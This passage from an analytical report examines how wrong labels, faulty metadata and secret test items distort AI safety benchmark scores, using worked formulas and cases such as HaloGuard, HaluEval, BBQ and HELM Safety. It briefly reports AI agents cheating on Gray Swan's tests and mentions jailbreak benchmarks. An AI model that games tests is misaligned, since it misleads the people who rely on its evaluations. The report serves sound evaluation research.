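Secrecy also prevents nearly every check in this report. Outsiders can't count the items, look for near-duplicates, test the answer key or read the labelling rule. Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat, for instance, averages results across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. That average could come from a single scenario in which a fifth of the runs counted as cheating. Whether those runs deserved the label depends on the scenario's wording and the rule for what counts as cheating. If a flaw in one scenario caused every run of a model to be counted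 as cheating, it would add four percentage points to that model's average.

Gray Swan offsets some of this with a public changelog, a page on its methods and a way to report errors. These let readers follow changes to the published results, but readers who have never seen an item are unlikely to notice that it is wrong. The main people who can find mistakes are therefore the company's own staff, who wrote the benchmarks.

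A tester could make a private test easier to trust in two ways without making the items public. It could publish a checksum of the files, which would later prove that nobody had changed them between two models' tests. It could also let an independent auditor inspect a random sample and publish the error rate. The audit is more valuable because the checksum would show only that the items stayed the same.

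Private items can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the prompts there and trust the developer not to train on them. Testers can avoid some of these problems by publishing a sample of items for outsiders to check, keeping the rest private, and replacing items over time. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate of the private items from the public ones, if the tester picked the sample at random.

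## How do these faults change published claims about model safety?

Wrong labels usually lower a good model's score and can put a worse model ahead of a better one when the two are close. Researchers have shown this in several published comparisons, though seldom on the best-known safety datasets. The error rates found so far are too low to explain the largest gaps between models.

### How wrong labels change a score

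Take a test with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and let e be the share of labels that are wrong. Let c be a guard model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and s the chance that it matches a wrong label. Its published accuracy is:

observed accuracy = (1 − e) × c + e × s

With only two labels, a guard that doesn't match a wrong label has given the right answer. Its real accuracy is therefore:

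true accuracy = (1 − e) × c + e × (1 − s)

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and two guards take the test:

| Guard | c | s | Observed accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 4% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Guard A is 5.5 points better than guard B but scores 3.7 points lower on the test. The test marks A wrong on nearly every mislabelled item because A answers correctly, and it gives B credit whenever B makes the same mistake as the label. A guard could behave like B if it was trained on data with the same errors, such as the training split of the same dataset.

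If a fraction e of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect guard model would score 1 − e, or 90% when e is 10%. If a guard scores higher, either it has matched some of the wrong labels or the estimate of e is too high.

The two guards swap ranks when e × (the difference in s) is larger than (1 − e) × (the difference in c). At an error rate of 10%, the difference in s must be more than nine times the difference in c. For A and B, it is 46 times as large. Rankings change when the label errors follow a pattern that one guard shares more than another. If the errors were random and each guard treated mislabelled items like any others, s would equal 1 − c, and the better guard would stay ahead, with its lead reduced by a fifth at the same 10% error rate.

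In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), replacing some of the labels reversed the ranking of two judges. The paper compares JEV, a method for judging answers automatically, with GPT-6 on 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether a judge can spot invented claims. JEV agreed with the published labels 87.5% of the time and GPT-6 86.7%. After human reviewers replaced 28 labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%.

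Correcting the labels raised JEV's score from 210 correct answers out of 240 to 230, and GPT-6's from 208 to 236. JEV must therefore have matched four of the 28 wrong labels, and GPT-6 none. Those four matches put JEV two answers ahead on the original labels, although GPT-6 was two ahead on the other 212. The corrected order isn't certain either, because a lead of six answers in 240 is small and the reviewers checked only a selected part of the sample.

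### Refusal tests

A refusal test has a similar problem when its list of harmful requests includes harmless ones. Suppose 12% of the prompts are harmless, and a model answers 95% of those but only 1% of the truly harmful ones. If the test counts every answer as unsafe, the reported unsafe rate is:

0.12 × 95% + 0.88 × 1% = 11.4% + 0.9% = 12.3%

A second model that answers half of the harmless prompts and 5% of the harmful ones would have a reported unsafe rate of 10.4%. It would look safer than the first model, although it is five times as likely to answer a harmful prompt.

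This error shrinks if a judge reads each answer and fails only harmful ones, because helpful replies to harmless requests then pass. But the judge can be too strict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test of harmful requests without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5.

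Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances and describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Whether the grader was wrong to fail them depends on whether the policy allows advice that reduces harm. If it wrongly failed about 1.7% of Fable 5.1's answers and none of Opus 5's, the two models would have the same score.

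### When errors flatter a model

A model that matches more than half of the wrong labels gets a score higher than its true accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong, a guard model that is right on 90% of the correctly labeled items and matches 80% of the wrong labels scores 89%, but its true accuracy is 83%.

Faulty metadata can also make a model look better than it is, even when the answer key is right. BBQ's bias score measures how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes, so the scoring script must identify the stereotyped option. It can do this by comparing a list of stereotyped groups with the labels on the options. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, found four undocumented mismatches between the list and the labels. For example, the list has "low SES" (socio-economic status) where the option has "lowSES", and "British" where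 the option has only "Europe".

In the affected categories, direct matching failed to identify the stereotyped option for 17–50% of items. Stereotyped answers to those items go uncounted, which makes bias look lower than it is. Kim and colleagues released corrected matching code. They also checked samples by hand, because a script that picked the wrong option could still appear to have fixed the problem. BBQ's accuracy score doesn't depend on this matching.

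### HaloGuard's corrected scores

The company Astroware AI rescored its own guard models after reviewing benchmark labels and published the results in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The two HaloGuard 1.0 models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, check a user's prompt before it reaches a chatbot. The seven test sets include ToxicChat, HarmBench and the test portion of WildGuardMix.

The reviewers took 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with the label. They judged each one by HaloGuard's "constitution", a set of 46 policies that Astroware wrote. They decided that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 unresolved. Astroware then recalculated the scores:

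| Model | Measure | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | F1 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
| 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8B | Safe prompts flagged | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| 4B | F1 | 92.1 | 95.9 |
| 4B | Harmful prompts missed | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| 4B | Safe prompts flagged | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The reviewers blamed the label for 77% of the prompts labeled harmful that HaloGuard had apparently missed, but for only 3% of the prompts labeled safe that it had flagged. These shares imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms, so about 98% of the corrections changed "harmful" to "safe".

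The published examples include requests for a joke about men, a plan for world domination and 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". None of these is dangerous. HaloGuard is meant to detect requests for harmful help, and Astroware explains that a prompt that only insults the chatbot should score near zero. ToxicChat also labels toxic language, so some of its labels may still be right under its own rule. The reviewers had no category for this difference in policy and could record such labels as wrong.

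Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Astroware gives the share of misses reviewed for only one test round, in which reviewers examined 74%. If they blamed the label for 77% of those, the smaller model's miss rate should fall to about 4.3%, not the reported 3.1%. Averaging across the seven test sets might explain the difference. For the larger model, the table of corrections starts from a miss rate of 9.6%, but another table in the same paper gives 7.7%.

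### Developers who judge their own models' mistakes

Astroware had an interest in rejecting labels, because each rejection raised its own score. It doesn't name the reviewers or say whether they were people or language models. The constitution was also the basis for HaloGuard's training data, and a guard trained to follow a set of rules will naturally do well when those rules are used to judge which labels are correct.

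Checking only the failures would have inflated the scores even if the reviewers had been neutral. HaloGuard probably matched some wrong labels too, for instance by flagging a harmless joke that is also labeled harmful in the dataset. A full correction would turn those successes into errors. Astroware calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because many failures went unreviewed, but that holds only if such matches are rare.

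Two audits outside safety suggest that label errors that offset each other can be common. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels of a set of difficult photographs turned 26% of one model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Because the model had started with more successes than errors, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 AI agents that write database queries. After corrections to the benchmark, the agents gained an average of 16.4 correct answers each and lost an average of 8.0.

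The corrected table covers only Astroware's models. PolyGuard-Qwen, the strongest rival in the paper, scored 87.0 on the original labels. A review of its failures would probably raise that score too, so comparing it with HaloGuard's corrected 95.3 would be unfair. HaloGuard ranks first even without the correction, since its smaller model led by 3.9 points on the original labels.

The result is worth taking seriously, partly because Astroware published both sets of scores and accepted 97% of the reviewed false alarms as its guard's own mistakes. Other audits, such as FutureAGI's relabelling and the CourtGuard audit of BeaverTails and ToxicChat, also changed many more labels to safe than to unsafe. But the students who relabelled difficult WildGuardMix prompts changed slightly more labels from safe to harmful than the reverse. The HaluEval correction is more persuasive in one respect, because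 it ranked the paper's own method below GPT-6.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of Astroware's next model, which checks a chatbot's answers as they appear. They classified 66.6% as the model's own mistakes, 19.4% as wrong labels and 18.1% as policy disagreements, with some errors in two groups. If all these errors came from the six test sets, about 600 of the 12,347 labels are wrong, or 5%. This estimate leaves out any wrong labels that matched the model's output.

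The headline scores for HaloGuard 2.0 use the original labels, but the review influenced them through the model's training. Lenin and colleagues grouped the model's genuine errors into types and generated 106,043 new training examples to correct them. They blocked copies of the test items and screened for near-duplicates, but the training still targeted weaknesses that the tests had revealed.

The HaloGuard team chose the model's decision thresholds on the test sets. Its F1 was 83.63, just ahead of 83.57 for the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard. When the team chose the thresholds on half of each test set and scored the model on the other half, F1 fell to 83.3, which would put HaloGuard behind. A lead of 0.06 points is also meaningless on a test where perhaps 5% of the labels are wrong.

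An outside team could avoid most of these problems by reviewing a random sample of all items without seeing any model's verdict, then rescoring every guard. Mo and colleagues did part of this with GuardZoo. Training eight guards on its labels raised their accuracies from 45–77% to 87–89%, which suggests that much of the original gap came from unfamiliarity with GuardZoo's rule.

The guards still differed on material from sources left out of training, where LlamaGuard3-8B had an F1 of 66 and Qwen3Guard-8B only 37. Mo and colleagues don't compare these results with scores on the original labels, so they can't show whether relabelling changed any guard's rank.

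### From datasets to company ratings

HELM Safety, a Stanford project, combines several of these datasets in one public ranking. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, describe its five tests: BBQ, HarmBench, XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly dangerous requests) and AnthropicRedTeam (38,961 attempts to provoke a chatbot). They launched it because developers reported so few comparable results. Of the 24 models in their table, 13 had no published result on any of the five tests. HELM Safety runs every model on the same items, so errors in those items remain but are the same for all models.

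The results also reach people who never look at the datasets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) uses them as an indicator for rating AI companies. It lists the scores of six models from version 1.16.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column below is calculated from those scores:

| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | Published average |
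|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for most of the differences among the six averages, which are within 0.04 of each other without it. AIMS, the Stanford database of test results, has pages for three of the other tests (*BBQ*, *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests*) and marks HELM's version of each as saturated. A serious fault in HarmBench could therefore change the companies' order, while a similar fault in SimpleSafetyTests would probably matter much less.

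Several known faults don't affect these averages. AnthropicRedTeam comes from the same repository as HH-RLHF, but HELM uses only its prompts and has a language model judge the new answers, so wrong preference labels in HH-RLHF can't change the score. The mismatched BBQ metadata can't either, because the average uses BBQ's accuracy, not its bias score.

A difference in method matters more. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure the effectiveness of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. But according to AIMS, version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety sends each request as written, whereas Mazeika and colleagues wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods and used their own classifier to judge the answers. If version 1.16.0 worked the same way, GPT-5's score of 0.98 shows that it refuses plain requests but gives little evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks.

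Sampling adds uncertainty. The full BBQ has 58,492 questions, but the data for version 1.17.0 covers only 999. At 97% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about one point, so BBQ scores of 0.96 and 0.97 don't clearly separate two models.

### What developers report in system cards

Anthropic still includes BBQ in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. The model correctly answered 89.9% of the questions that gave enough context, compared with 84.1% for Mythos 5. It scored 100% on the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always that nobody can tell.

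Before the release, Anthropic updated its software for running BBQ and recalculated the scores of older models, so scores within the card can be compared fairly. But Anthropic doesn't explain the update beside the results, so readers can't tell whether it fixed a fault in the data, in the scoring or in neither. Anyone who compares the new 89.9% with a score from an earlier card may be comparing results from two versions of the test.

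Anthropic also replaced its test of influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts. It gave broader coverage as its reason, not faulty labels. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and it counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful. To test refusals, Anthropic uses its own prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Outsiders can't check these prompts or Gray Swan's.

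Some cards have a place for public corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has a changelog, where the company corrected a chart description and the model's name on several figures two days after publication. A company could announce corrected benchmark labels in the same way. The September card also lists results for "CritPT-Corrected" among its ability tests, and the name suggests that Anthropic will use a repaired benchmark when one exists. Other developers may handle faulty tests differently.

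### Which conclusions have changed?

Corrections have changed some published rankings, but the effect varies. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a test of whether models see objects that aren't in a picture. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same on some measures, but on another, two versions of InternVL2.5 dropped to the bottom. The ranking of the database agents also changed significantly after their test was corrected. On the difficult photographs, the old and new rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means identical.

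Correcting errors can also shrink one model's lead over another without reversing their ranking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a test of whether models apply written rules. In the tax part, 27 of the 300 reference answers needed correcting because they wrongly allowed a subtotal to fall below zero. Rescoring the same responses cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to four. The corrected scores would still support a claim that Haiku was slightly better, but not that it was much better.

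The chat section of MSSBench tests whether models can tell if a request is safe in the situation pictured. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is fine from above a rail yard but dangerous when standing on the track. The benchmark's main fault was in its image files. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports that the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that labeled every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models.

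Barrios and Barrios released a smaller version with 88 pairs of scenes, on which the picture-size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first, with 88.4% on the original and 92.0% on the new version. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both but fell from second place to fourth. Differences of up to 4.5 points on the smaller version could be due to chance, so the new order below first place is uncertain. The study shows that a score of 82% on the original isn't evidence that a model understood the scene, but it doesn't show that the commercial models used picture size.

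For most published comparisons, no corrected version exists. But the formulas for accuracy give a limit. Wrong labels can change the gap between two models by at most 2e, so reversing a gap requires an error rate of at least half its size:

| Reported comparison | Gap | Smallest error rate that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over Grok-4, HarmBench in HELM Safety | 58 points | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B over LlamaGuard3-8B, GuardZoo | 7 points | 3.5% |
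| GPT-5 over Claude Sonnet 4.5, HarmBench in HELM Safety | 6 points | 3% |
| Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, BBQ questions with enough context | 5.8 points | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick over Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench in HELM Safety | 1 point | 0.5% |

These limits describe the worst case, in which the leading model matches every wrong label and the other model matches none. In the HaluEval comparison, JEV matched 14% of the wrong labels and GPT-6 matched 0%. With the same difference and 10% of labels wrong, correcting the labels would change the gap between two models by about three points. This is only one case, but it suggests that leads of one or two points on such a test deserve little trust. A lead of six points would usually remain, unless one model had learned the dataset's errors.

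GPT-5's lead over Grok-4 on plain harmful requests is therefore robust. So is the finding that training on HH-RLHF made small models refuse far more unsafe prompts, since refusals rose from almost none to roughly half. The direction of both results holds, but the exact percentages could be wrong by several points. The metadata fault also barely affects Mythos 5.1's near-zero bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions, because the model correctly answered "unknown" essentially every time, leaving almost no stereotyped answers for the script to miss.
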